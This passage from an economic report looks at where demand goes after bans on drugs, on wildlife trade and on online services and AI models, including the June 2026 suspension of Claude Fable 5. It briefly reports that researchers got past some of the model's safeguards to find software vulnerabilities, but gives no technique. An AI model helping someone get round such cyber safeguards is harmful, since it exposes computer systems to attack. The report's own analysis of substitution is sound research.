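The United Kingdom followed with a ban on supplying new psychoactive drugs in May 2016. According to a 2018 Home Office review, hundreds of shops stopped selling them and street dealers took over much of the trade. Use among 16- to 24-year-olds in England and Wales fell from 2.6 to 1.2 per cent in a year. Registered deaths involving the drugs fell from 123 in 2016 to 61 in 2017, then returned to 125 in 2018. Occasional users seem to have stopped, but synthetic cannabinoids remained common among prisoners and homeless people, who are more likely to be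 harmed by them. Harm can therefore fall by less than the number of users.

These laws nearly eliminate shifts to legal substitutes by banning the substitutes too. Users can then stop, drink more alcohol or buy from a dealer.

A ban on one family of drugs can leave suppliers free to sell the ingredients or switch to another family. In May 2019 China banned all drugs related to fentanyl. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl to the United States almost stopped, but Chinese companies sold ingredients to Mexican traffickers, who made the drug themselves. In the same year, laboratories in Europe and North America began finding nitazenes, a separate family of opioids that the ban didn't cover. Some are stronger than fentanyl. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the ban encouraged the switch to nitazenes.

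Deaths involving nitazenes in England and Wales rose from 52 in 2023 to 195 in 2024. Britain banned 14 nitazenes by name in March 2024 and extended the ban to the wider family in January 2025. China banned the family that July. The European Union's drugs agency recorded 101 new psychoactive drugs in 2014, 26 in 2023 and 47 in 2024, so new compounds still appear, but more slowly than in 2014. These counts don't measure how many people use each drug, and one widely sold drug can do more harm than dozens that few people take.

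### A disrupted methamphetamine supply

Users don't always switch to another drug. In May 1995 the DEA shut down two companies that had supplied illegal methamphetamine producers in the United States with more than half of their key ingredients. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) tracked the effects using price records and data from California.

The price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 per cent. Hospital admissions involving amphetamines fell by about 50 per cent and treatment admissions by 35 per cent. Use of the drug among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent. This last measure comes from urine tests, so it doesn't depend on anyone admitting to a crime.

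Dobkin and Nicosia found little sign that users had switched to other drugs such as cocaine or heroin, and no substantial fall in property or violent crime. Users may have not switched partly because the shortage was brief, so they could cut down and wait. California's dealers in other drugs also had little time to win new customers.

The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests came close to their old levels within 18 months. If admissions fell by half and then recovered at a steady rate over those 18 months, the operation prevented about four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. Switching to other drugs offset little of this benefit.

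It ended because producers found other supplies. In a review of later research, Alpert and colleagues report that further controls on specific ingredients also raised prices only briefly, because producers could switch to unregulated ones.

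## Sales and trade records after wildlife bans

Wildlife bans usually name particular species and leave similar ones legal to sell. Sellers tell buyers which species they are offering, so auction and customs records can show trade moving from a banned species to a legal one. But many wildlife markets are small and erratic, and few researchers have estimated what would have happened without the ban.

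### Japan's ban on three pond animals

On 10 February 2020 Japan banned commercial trade in the giant water bug, the Tokyo salamander and the golden venus chub, a small freshwater fish. Nobody may catch or transfer them for sale, or advertise them, but people may still catch one to keep. *特定第二種国内希少野生動植物種の選定について*, the Ministry of the Environment's paper on how it chose the species, explains that species like these live around farmland, produce many young and recover quickly if their habitat improves. The ministry was mainly worried about dealers catching them in bulk, so it exempted people who catch them to keep.

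Kubo and colleagues collected 11 years of records from Japan's leading online auction site, covering nine years before the ban and two after. The ban nearly ended open sales there. Afterward, the site recorded one sale of a giant water bug, one of a chub and none of the salamander.

To find likely substitutes, the researchers first looked for legal species sold under the same Japanese name as a banned one. They then checked which other species appeared in related Google searches. For the water bug, they found imported giant water bugs, a large diving beetle called *Cybister chinensis* and a water scorpion. They found none for the salamander or the fish, so they used the three closest relatives on sale for each.

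Kubo and colleagues estimated the effect with synthetic difference-in-differences, which combines the two methods described at the start of this report. It blends the sales of other species from the same auction category, such as other amphibians, so that they move in parallel with the substitutes' sales before the ban. The two sales levels can differ because the method compares changes. The method also gives more weight to the earlier years that best predict the comparison species' later sales. Before applying it, they removed seasonal patterns, because people buy more of these animals in summer.

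| Substitutes for | Extra sales, first year | 95% interval | Extra sales, two years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant water bug | 17.54 | 14.03 to 21.06 | 22.01 | 17.62 to 26.39 |
| Tokyo salamander | 10.06 | 2.73 to 17.39 | 3.58 | −17.05 to 24.22 |
| Golden venus chub | 6.19 | 0.12 to 12.25 | 6.22 | −2.19 to 14.64 |

All three effects are statistically significant in the first year, but only the water-bug effect is significant over two years. Kubo and colleagues conclude that the other two effects disappeared. That is reasonable for salamanders, where the estimate fell by almost two-thirds. The fish estimate became less precise but did not fall, so the extra fish sales may well have continued.

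### How much of the lost trade moved

The table shows sales per species per quarter. Each banned animal had three substitutes, so the quarterly total for all three is three times the figure shown. Dividing that total by the banned animal's average quarterly sales gives a rough diversion ratio. Over the nine years before the ban, the site recorded 3,056 sales of the water bug, 306 of the salamander and 505 of the chub.

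| Banned animal | Its sales per quarter before the ban | Extra sales of three substitutes, first year | Ratio | Range from the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant water bug | 84.9 | 52.6 | 0.62 | 0.50 to 0.74 |
| Tokyo salamander | 8.5 | 30.2 | 3.6 | 0.96 to 6.1 |
| Golden venus chub | 14.0 | 18.6 | 1.3 | 0.03 to 2.6 |

Diversion alone can't explain the salamander and fish ratios. A ratio of 3.6 would mean that everyone who could no longer buy a Tokyo salamander bought three or four other salamanders instead.

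Some of the excess may be noise, because both ranges include values below 1, although the salamander range only just does. The nine-year average may also understate recent demand. The site recorded about 50 sales of Tokyo salamanders in the busiest quarter, compared with an average of 8.5. If people would have bought 30 a quarter in 2020 anyway, the ratio would be 1, but that is three and a half times the average.

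Salamander sales were also growing for other reasons. Ueno and Eguchi (2023), in *Monitoring trade of rare wildlife species at Internet auctions*, counted sales of all small salamanders on one of Japan's largest auction sites. Sales rose from around 200 a year to 1,117 in 2020, which Ueno and Eguchi attribute to a few people who advertised frequently. The two best-selling species, the clouded salamander and the Japanese black salamander, are among the three substitutes that Kubo and colleagues chose. Kubo and colleagues attribute about 120 extra sales a year to the ban, a small part of this growth.

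A change in taxonomy may also have increased sales of the substitutes. Ueno and Eguchi found that sales more than doubled after scientists described hidden species within a known one, presumably because collectors then wanted each of them. Scientists split the clouded salamander into several species in 2019, a year before the ban. Kubo and colleagues merged newly described species back into the original ones, so their sales figures for the substitutes would include any extra sales from the split.

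Sales of an animal can rise sharply on such a site without any ban. According to The Asahi Shimbun's *Overhunting feared after online newt sales top 5,000 a year* (2021), sales of Japanese fire belly newts rose from about 100 a year until 2015 to more than 5,000 in both 2018 and 2019.

The pandemic reached Japan just as the ban began, and people stuck at home may have wanted pets. Registrations of Asian arowana, a protected aquarium fish, rose from about 5,400 in 2019 to 8,774 in 2020. *希少野生動植物種の国内流通の現況*, a report on trade in rare species by Japan's Ministry of the Environment, suggests that stay-at-home demand may explain the jump. Kubo and colleagues reply that there is no reason the pandemic would have affected substitutes and comparison species differently. But their method compares numbers of sales, so equal percentage rises can still look like an effect of the ban if the substitutes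 sold more than the comparison species in the blend.

A simpler explanation for the fish result is that other species gained protection at the same time. Japan's cabinet approved protection for 63 species on 17 January 2020, including the three in the study, according to the Ministry of the Environment's summary of protected species, *国内希少野生動植物種の指定状況*. Kubo and colleagues looked for other policies that might have distorted the comparison and found none. A bitterling, another small freshwater fish, also gained protection that February. Terui (2023), in *Actual sales of Acheilognathus tabira nakamurae on internet auctions*, found 723 auction sales of it since 2011, or about 20 a quarter, and reports that the new rules stopped them, at least on the surface. If its buyers turned to the same substitutes as the chub's buyers, the two fish together lost about 34 sales a quarter, and the ratio drops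 from 1.3 to 0.55.

### How far to trust the water-bug estimate

Two independent reviewers assessed *Banning wildlife trade can boost demand for unregulated threatened species* for The Unjournal before publication. One reviewer, Jia Huan Liew, thought the choice of substitutes was well justified for water bugs but not for salamanders or fish, because pet buyers may care more about size and appearance than ancestry. He also noted that some of the comparison species were in the same genus as the banned salamander, so buyers might have switched to those too, and asked whether an unrelated group, such as turtles, would make a better comparison.

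Salamander buyers had other options, since Ueno and Eguchi recorded sales of 28 small salamander species between 2011 and 2020. Kubo and colleagues argue that putting a species in the wrong group makes their estimates too low, because comparison species that gain displaced buyers hide part of the effect. If they are right, the true salamander ratio is above 3.6, which makes it even less plausible as a measure of diversion and suggests that something other than the ban was raising sales.

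The water-bug result is much stronger. The substitutes include insects sold under the same name, the market was larger, and the effect lasted two years. The ratio is 0.62 in the first year and 0.78 over both years. These figures may be too high, because the nine-year average does not show changes in demand. If sales would have been 120 a quarter in 2020 instead of 85, the first-year ratio would be 0.44.

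If trading the substitutes is as harmful as trading the giant water bug, a ratio of 0.62 means that the ban removed 38 per cent of the harm. That estimate leaves out people who now legally catch their own water bugs, and sales outside the auction site. The second reviewer for The Unjournal raised the possibility of a black market and was 70 to 75 per cent confident in the study's main claim.

The harm ratio is hard to judge because the records count sales and do not measure how removing each animal affected the wild population. Terui found that sellers described 73 per cent of the bitterlings as captive-bred and only 5.5 per cent as wild-caught. A shift to a captive-bred substitute might do little damage if the sellers are telling the truth. But *Cybister chinensis* is itself threatened and has died out in five Japanese prefectures, and Japan banned commercial trade in it in January 2023.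 Kubo and colleagues warn that this could start a cycle in which each ban pushes buyers to another species that then needs its own ban. Imported water bugs may come from countries that can't manage the extra hunting, and they may spread disease or become invasive if owners release them.

### What CITES records can show

Most of the other evidence comes from CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora, which took effect in 1975. Its members, 184 states and the European Union, place species in three appendices. *A theory of change to improve conservation outcomes through CITES* (2025) reports 1,099 species in Appendix I, which bans commercial international trade in wild specimens, and 39,230 in Appendix II, which allows trade under permits. Appendix III covers species that one country protects and for which it wants other countries' help controlling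 trade. The treaty governs trade across borders, so a species in Appendix I may still be legal to sell within a country.

Members report their permits each year, and the resulting database held more than 18 million records by 2019. *Illegal Wildlife Trade* (‘t Sas-Rolfes, Challender and colleagues, 2019) notes that countries use different codes and units for the same product, and that some reports are wrong or missing.

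A worse problem for studying substitution is that the database doesn't cover unlisted species. When buyers move from a listed species to an unlisted one, CITES records show the drop in trade in the first but not the increase in the second. If CITES lists the substitute years later, its trade may seem to begin that year. Customs records can show the missing trade only when they identify the species, and many customs codes combine several species.

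Seizure records cover illegal trade, but they depend on how hard officials look. ‘t Sas-Rolfes and colleagues note that richer countries tend to detect and report more, and that customs officers are more likely to miss products that are easy to hide or that they give low priority. Suppose smugglers move 1,000 lion skeletons a year and officers find 2 per cent of them. If the officers learn to recognise lion bone and find 6 per cent, seizures triple even though the trade hasn't changed.

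### Trade before a ban starts

CITES members publish proposals months before they vote, and a new listing normally takes effect 90 days after the meeting. Traders can therefore buy and sell before the rules change, which is called the anticipation effect. *Can Bans Stimulate Wildlife Trade?* (Rivalan et al., 2007) examined 46 animal species that moved from Appendix II to Appendix I between 1980 and 2003. The bans took effect 240 to 420 days after they were proposed, and legal trade in the year before a ban rose by 135 per cent on average. The study had no comparison group, and governments often propose a ban because trade is already growing, so part of the rise might have happened anyway.

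Japan gave much less notice, announcing the ban on the three pond animals on 25 December 2019, 47 days before it began. Even so, the average price of a giant water bug in that last quarter was $117, compared with $33 over all nine years. Kubo and colleagues left the quarter out of their main estimates for this reason.

Diversion ratios are hard to measure when people buy early because they expect a ban. Suppose people normally buy 100 tortoises a year, but the threat of a ban raises sales to 235 in the year before it starts. After the ban, legal sales of the tortoise fall to zero and sales of a similar species rise by 50. The diversion ratio is 50/100, or 0.5, measured against normal sales, but 50/235, or 0.21, measured against the year before the ban. The 135 extra tortoises can also supply buyers for about 16 months at the normal rate, so some people may not look for a substitute until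 later.

Over a longer period, the spike matters less for total trade. A fully effective ban would prevent 1,000 sales in ten years, and the 135 extra sales would offset only 13.5 per cent of that. But if only 500 tortoises were left in the wild, catching 235 in one year could be worse than catching 100 a year while the population keeps breeding.

The economists Hugo Mialon, Tilman Klumpp and Michael Williams looked for this kind of damage among all 41 mammal and 20 reptile species that received a CITES trade ban between 1979 and 2018. They compared changes in each species' official threat level with changes for species that had no ban. A ban reduced mammals' chance of being classed as endangered or worse by up to 17 per cent but increased reptiles' chance by up to 42.6 per cent (Clark, 2022, *International trade bans on endangered species tend to help mammals*).

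Legal trade in reptiles jumped before the bans, but trade in mammals did not. This may be because many of the reptiles are small and easy to catch and ship, so traders can respond quickly. Mialon therefore recommends banning trade while a species is only near threatened and can better survive a surge in trade before the ban.

The reptile result rests on only 20 species, and only two of them, both crocodiles, improved. Governments also tend to ban trade in species that are already at risk, and those may keep declining whatever happens to trade. The researchers had no data on other conservation measures, which may have helped the mammals.

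Displacement could also bias this comparison. If a ban leads hunters to switch to the comparison species, that species does worse and the ban looks more effective than it was. Mialon cites two gazelle species that improved from endangered to vulnerable after bans in 2007, while the related Dorcas gazelle, which had no ban, stayed vulnerable. The Dorcas gazelle lives in similar places, so hunters might well have switched to it. Its category didn't get worse, which is mild evidence against a large shift, but a population can shrink considerably without changing category.

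### Eels

Eel farms in East Asia can't breed eels commercially, so they buy young wild eels, known as glass eels, and fatten them. CITES restrictions on the European eel took effect in March 2009, and the European Union stopped all exports of the species at the end of 2010. Farms could still legally buy glass eels of other species, including the American eel.

In 2010, fishers in Maine landed about 3,200 pounds of glass eels and earned about $185 a pound, according to state records. In 2012 they landed about 21,600 pounds at almost $1,870 a pound. Because the price rose tenfold along with the catch, demand must have risen, not just the number of eels or fishers.

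The loss of European eels probably contributed to the higher demand, but catches of the Japanese eel, which the farms prefer, were also poor in those years. Either shortage would have sent buyers to Maine, and the records don't show how much of the rise each one caused.

Illegal trade probably met more of the displaced demand than Maine did. Europol, the European police agency, has estimated that smugglers take up to 100 tonnes of European glass eels to Asia a year. Maine's increase was about 8 tonnes. That figure understates the legal shift, because other parts of the Americas also supplied glass eels, and the smuggling figure is only a police estimate of a trade that nobody can count. Even so, a study that looked only at legal substitutes would miss much of the response to the ban.

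### A wild-bird ban with little displacement

The European Union suspended imports of wild birds in October 2005 because of bird flu, and made the ban permanent in July 2007. Reino and colleagues (2017), in *Networks of Global Bird Invasion Altered by Regional Trade Ban*, used CITES records from 1995 to 2011 to see where the trade went. They found that new routes opened to North America, Africa and southern Asia, but that total trade fell by about 90 per cent, from roughly 1.3 million wild-caught birds a year to 130,000.

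Before the ban, EU countries imported about two-thirds of these wild birds, or some 870,000 a year. After the ban, the annual world total fell by about 1.17 million, which is more than the whole EU trade. Other countries must therefore have imported fewer wild birds overall, too, even though some new routes opened. In these records, there was no net diversion to other countries.

This is the clearest case in the wildlife records of a ban without a large shift to other markets. One likely reason is that exporters had depended on European customers and couldn't quickly find hundreds of thousands of new ones. European buyers also couldn't switch to other imported wild birds, because the ban covered all of those birds.

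The fall also had other causes. Bird flu led other governments to restrict imports, which would have reduced trade even without an EU ban. Ghana also withdrew many small African songbirds from Appendix III in 2007, so later trade in them didn't have to appear in CITES records. Reino and colleagues counted only wild-caught birds, so their figures don't measure how many Europeans switched to captive-bred ones. Such a switch would do little harm to wild populations unless dealers passed off wild birds as captive-bred.

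### Lion bone and tiger bone

China banned trade in tiger bone, an ingredient in traditional medicine and wine, in 1993. In 2008 South Africa began allowing exports of captive lions' skeletons to Laos. *A Roaring Trade?* (Williams et al., 2017) reports that from then on more than 6,000 skeletons, weighing at least 70 tonnes, were shipped to East and Southeast Asia.

Lion bone is an obvious substitute for tiger bone because it looks like it and serves the same purpose. But the ban on tiger bone poorly explains when the lion bone trade began, because the trade started 15 years later and demand had existed for years by then. South African breeders already raised lions for trophy hunters, who usually wanted only the skin and skull. The remaining bones were a cheap by-product that breeders gained by selling.

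Many final customers may not have known they were buying lion bone. If a dealer grinds up lion bone and sells it as tiger, the customer hasn't chosen a substitute and would report buying tiger bone in a consumer survey. The harm depends on whether this supply replaces bone from poached tigers or sustains a market that would otherwise shrink, which export records alone can't show.

South Africa set a quota of 800 lion skeletons in 2017. A court ruled against the government's quotas in 2019, and the government has not set one since. This reversal offers a second, weak test of substitution. Tiger poaching should rise if lion bone had been replacing tiger bone, but poaching is so hard to measure that only a very large change would be visible.

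### Rosewood

Chinese makers of classical furniture use a group of dark, dense timbers called *hongmu*, or rosewood. A national standard issued in 2000 named 33 qualifying species, so the industry had an official list of substitutes. China imported 3.5 million cubic metres of *hongmu* between 2000 and 2013, nearly half of it from the countries around the Mekong, according to *Routes of Extinction* (2014) by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group.

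CITES listed Siamese rosewood, one of the most valuable rosewoods, in Appendix II in June 2013. Traders soon bought more of other rosewood species from Myanmar and West Africa. The Environmental Investigation Agency later reported that Nigeria alone had sent China more than 1.4 million illegally cut logs of the African rosewood *Pterocarpus erinaceus*, and that officials had issued the permits only after the logs were exported.

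This is consistent with displacement, but imports from West Africa had begun to grow before 2013. Rising incomes in China were increasing demand for every kind of *hongmu*, and loggers had already cut down most of the large Siamese rosewoods. Buyers would have needed other species even without the CITES listing, and nobody has a good estimate of how much of the later growth the listing caused.

### Elephant and mammoth ivory

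The economic models discussed earlier suggest that mammoth ivory lowers the price of elephant ivory, but trade records are weaker evidence of what caused the shift to mammoth ivory. In October 1989, CITES members agreed to ban international trade in elephant ivory. Hong Kong, the main market for mammoth tusks, imported fewer than 9 tonnes a year between 2000 and 2003, and an average of 31 tonnes a year between 2007 and 2013.

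Africa exported several hundred tonnes of elephant ivory a year in the 1980s. Even if the ban caused all of Hong Kong's later imports of mammoth ivory, those imports replaced at most about a tenth of that weight.

The delay of more than ten years again has several possible explanations. Hong Kong's traders held about 670 tonnes of elephant ivory when the ban came, as much as 21 years of mammoth ivory imports at the later rate, so carvers had little need for a substitute at first. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which made it easier for Siberian collectors to sell abroad. Chinese incomes also rose quickly in the 2000s, when demand for all ivory was growing. Inspectors can usually tell a raw mammoth tusk from an elephant's by the angle of the fine lines in a cross-section, but small carvings are harder to tell apart, so traders can sell elephant ivory as mammoth.

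### Banning the substitutes too

CITES allows members to list a species because it looks like a threatened one. The aim is to help inspectors, but such a listing can also restrict a substitute before buyers switch to it. In January 2017, CITES extended its controls from a few species of *Dalbergia*, the main rosewood genus, to the whole genus, and added *Pterocarpus erinaceus*. Stricter rules don't stop the trade by themselves, though. *A theory of change to improve conservation outcomes through CITES* reports that logging companies in Ghana misused permits for salvaged timber to export illegally cut *Pterocarpus*.

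Members have been less willing to do this for eels. In late 2025 they rejected a proposal to list all the other freshwater eels alongside the European one. CITES listed turtle species gradually, and illegal harvesting repeatedly moved to species it hadn't yet listed. That pattern resembles what happened when new drugs were banned one at a time, although drug makers, unlike hunters, can create new substitutes.

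Before a ban, governments rarely ask what buyers will turn to instead. Earthmind's *Can biological evidence alone tell us how wildlife trade policies will work?* describes Daniel Challender's review of about two decades of CITES proposals, which contained plenty of biological information but little about prices or market size. Only 16 per cent of the proposals involved consultation beyond national CITES authorities, and fewer than 1 per cent involved people who use or trade the species.

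Some conservationists want to reverse the system and ban trade in every wild species unless a government has approved it. This would protect newly discovered species immediately, so collectors couldn't legally switch to a salamander that scientists had just named. But researchers quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Reverse approach is not a silver bullet* point out that it wouldn't automatically improve enforcement or reduce demand. Buyers who still wanted an animal would have to choose between an approved species, a captive-bred one if the law allowed it, and an illegal seller.

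## Usage records after online services and AI models were cut off

Online services record every visit, so researchers could use their logs to track where users go after a ban far more precisely than they can with sales or customs records. But companies rarely publish these logs, so researchers usually rely on public data such as search trends and shared code.

Since 2023, more than 20 American states have begun requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses synthetic controls to estimate how the laws changed Google searches. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51 per cent, while searches for the largest site that didn't comply rose by 48 per cent. Searches for ways round the checks rose by 24 per cent.

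The first two figures are percentages of different totals, so they don't by themselves show an almost complete shift. If people had searched for the complying site 100 times and its rival 50 times, the rival would have gained 24 of the 51 lost searches, a diversion ratio of 0.47. Search data also leave out regular visitors who go straight to a site's address. The harm ratio is probably close to 1, since a child who moves to the rival site finds much the same material there.

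In an early case involving an AI service, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI at the end of March 2023 to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe, using their public work on the code-sharing site GitHub. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. An earlier paper by the same economists found that people also used more tools to bypass the block. Neither result gives a diversion ratio, because code on GitHub didn't show which programmers had used ChatGPT or what they replaced it with.

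### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A much more informative case came in June 2026, when the American company Anthropic had to withdraw its newest AI model, Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it. The model was one of the most capable in the world and had safeguards to block help with cyberattacks. Anthropic gave a version with fewer safeguards, Mythos 5, only to a small group of trusted organisations to use in defending computer systems.

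On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. A law firm's note to clients, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, says this was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

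The government acted after Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, those models have a harm ratio of about 1 for this task, and moving users to them did not reduce the harm from it.

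But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in that conclusion. It also says that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, is better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If the danger was that someone would get past all of Fable 5's safeguards, an older model's harm ratio would be well below 1.

The government began to relax the controls on 26 June by letting Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

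Displacement is easier to measure after the suspension than after most of the bans described so far. Customers had no warning, so they couldn't switch early, and they couldn't stock up because Fable 5 ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. The usage records are therefore free of the anticipation effect that complicates the wildlife records.

The order also left Anthropic's other models on sale, including a close substitute. At least one rival company's newest model was harder to get. Soon after the order, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve every customer for GPT-5.6, the newspaper Dawn reported.

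### Where Fable 5's users went

Programmers propose changes to shared code through "pull requests" on GitHub. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line to each request that names the Claude model used. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used these lines to follow 297 developers who had at least one public pull request naming Fable 5 before the suspension.

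While Fable 5 was available, it accounted for 82.3 per cent of the group's pull requests with a Claude line. Between 15 and 30 June, its share was 0.9 per cent, and Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still available, accounted for 74.6 per cent.

Fable 5 therefore lost 81.4 percentage points. The diversion ratio to Opus 4.8 also depends on that model's share before the suspension, which Hua doesn't report. It was at most 17.7 per cent, since Fable 5 had the rest. So the ratio is between 0.70 (if Opus 4.8 started at 17.7 per cent and gained 56.9 points) and 0.92 (if it started at zero and gained 74.6). Hua says the group's other pull requests mostly named Opus 4.8. If that was also true before the suspension, the ratio is in the lower half of this range.

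The calculation assumes that each pull request names one model and that the number of requests with a Claude line stayed the same. The second assumption is wrong, because Claude lines appeared in 16.5 per cent of all the group's pull requests while Fable 5 was available but in 6.7 per cent during the suspension. The table applies Hua's percentages to 1,000 pull requests in each period.

| Out of 1,000 pull requests | Fable 5 available | Fable 5 suspended |
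|---|---|---|
| Named Fable 5 | 136 | 1 |
| Named Opus 4.8 | 0 to 29 | 50 |
| Had another Claude line | 0 to 29 | 16 |
| Had no Claude line | 835 | 933 |

On these figures, Fable 5 lost 135 pull requests and Opus 4.8 gained between 21 and 50, so the diversion ratio is only 0.15 to 0.37. Requests without a Claude line rose by 98, and nobody knows how developers wrote those. The ratio is closer to the top of the range if they used Opus 4.8 without naming it, and closer to the bottom if they used another company's model or wrote the code themselves.

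A change in labelling probably explains much of the difference. Hua notes that developers named the model more often in the days after Fable 5's release, and that the 6.7 per cent during the suspension matches the level before it. They may have enjoyed showing that they were using the new model, then returned to their usual habits. But only 84 of the 253 developers who opened a pull request during the suspension opened one with a Claude line. The 74.6 per cent figure therefore describes a minority of the group, and whether the others had moved to a rival can't be determined from the record.

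The three days before the suspension are also a poor guide to normal demand. Hua's totals imply that the group opened about twice as many pull requests a day then as in the weeks before or after. Part of this surge comes from how Hua selected the group, because developers who were busy in those three days were more likely to try the new model.

Fable 5 would probably have lost some users in late June even without the order. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), Anthropic planned to remove it from subscription plans on 23 June and charge for it separately. The right comparison for the second half of the suspension is therefore the usage expected if many subscribers had to pay extra.

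The 297 developers were also early adopters who already used Anthropic's own tool, so going back to Opus 4.8 was easy for them. Most had used Fable 5 for no more than three days, and a recent upgrade is easier to give up than a product they had relied on for years.

### The partial return to Fable 5

After Fable 5 came back, it accounted for only 26.9 per cent of the group's Claude pull requests between 2 and 15 July. There are simpler explanations for this than a lasting change in habits caused by the short ban.

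In July, 33.7 per cent of the group's Claude pull requests included no model name. One developer, who used a custom label, wrote 82 per cent of these. Without that developer's share of those requests, Fable 5's share would be about 37 per cent.

Anthropic had also made the model less attractive. Subscribers could use it for only half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and after that they had to pay for usage credits. A new safety filter blocked more harmless programming requests than before and sent them to Opus 4.8. Some developers may instead have tried Sonnet 5, which Anthropic had released on 30 June. Hua's data can't separate these causes from any loyalty to Opus 4.8 that developers formed during the suspension.

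### How much developers lost by switching

A good substitute lets people switch without losing much. Hua mainly wanted to test this for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Fable 5 solved 80.0 per cent of the problems in SWE-Bench Pro, a standard programming test, compared with 69.2 per cent for Opus 4.8. Hua wanted to know whether that lead helped developers get more of their own work done.

The study measured the share of pull requests merged (accepted into the project) within seven days. It used difference-in-differences to compare the 297 developers with 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 and never named Fable 5. The 297 developers' merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. The data are compatible with a small loss, no effect or a modest gain.

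That estimate covers everything the developers did with Claude, including work where they chose another model. Fable 5's share was on average 54 points higher in the two periods when it was available than during the suspension. Dividing 1.4 by 0.54 gives a gain of 2.7 points for each pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0.

The merge rate had little room to rise because the group had already merged 92.7 per cent of its pull requests in the two weeks before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of 2,019 requests, the developers who opened them had merged 95 per cent themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge shows that the developer was satisfied, but the quality of the code could still have fallen.

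Other measures had more room to change, but they didn't show a clear benefit either. The share of pull requests merged within an hour started at about 74 per cent and changed by 0.0 percentage points (interval −5.8 to +5.8). The group's pace also stayed about the same, at 4.8 pull requests per developer per day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it. Hua compares the result with Italy's ChatGPT ban, when experienced developers' overall output didn't change.

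Hua suggests that developers mostly give AI tools tasks that the older model can already do. If so, most Fable 5 users had little reason to look beyond Opus 4.8, which is consistent with the higher range for the diversion ratio. But this is weak evidence about the harm ratio. The government was worried about cyberattacks, and two models can be equally useful for routine programming even if one is far more dangerous when used by a skilled attacker.

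### Substitution between companies

Researchers can use data from OpenRouter to see whether users move between companies. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of AI models through one connection. It publishes how many tokens each model processes every day. AI companies measure use in tokens, which are pieces of words.

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) used these records to study three model releases between January and April 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell immediately, but use of comparable models from OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro also gained users quickly, without a visible drop in use of any competing model. Fradkin concludes that the two Gemini releases mainly expanded the market.

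Hua's data suggest that new Claude models mostly replace older Claude models, so users who lose the newest one will probably go back to the previous one. In the nested logit, Claude models belong in one nest with a high σ, at least for programming.

Evidence from model releases may not predict the effects of a ban, because removing an option may not simply reverse the effect of adding one. Fradkin also compared use before and after each release without a control group. Rivals have narrowed the gap since early 2025. OpenRouter's data also leave out people who use a company's own app or buy from it directly, and its customers do an unusual amount of programming and role-play.

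Fradkin also found that popular apps on OpenRouter used several companies' models at once. Developers who already use a second model can move work to it without learning a new tool, so substitution between companies may be easier than the Claude release implies.

### The rise of Chinese open models

Some press reports described the effects of the June restrictions very differently. Dawn reported that they had "sparked growing interest" in open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no government can later withdraw it. Dawn cited OpenRouter figures in which the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 per cent in January to 33 per cent in June.

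Most of that fall came before the order of 12 June. Chinese models first overtook American ones on OpenRouter in February, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, an analysis of daily data from the French business site JDN, found that Chinese models had been ahead almost every day since about 19 March. American companies had sent more than 30 per cent of their OpenRouter tokens to Chinese models every week since 8 February, compared with 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to CNBC figures reported by Quartz (2026).

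*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post with no named author, gives each company's weekly share for four weeks in June, which makes it possible to look for a change around the date of the order. The table totals the shares of the three American companies and of the five Chinese ones (DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax, Tencent and Z.ai). It also shows Z.ai separately because the company released GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, four days after the order.

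| Week in June 2026 | Three American companies (%) | Five Chinese companies (%) | Z.ai alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 33.0 | 66.8 | 0 |
| 9–15 (Fable 5 released, then suspended) | 32.3 | 67.6 | 0 |
| 16–22 (GLM-5.2 released) | 29.7 | 67.2 | 4.7 |
| 23–29 | 29.4 | 65.8 | 6.7 |

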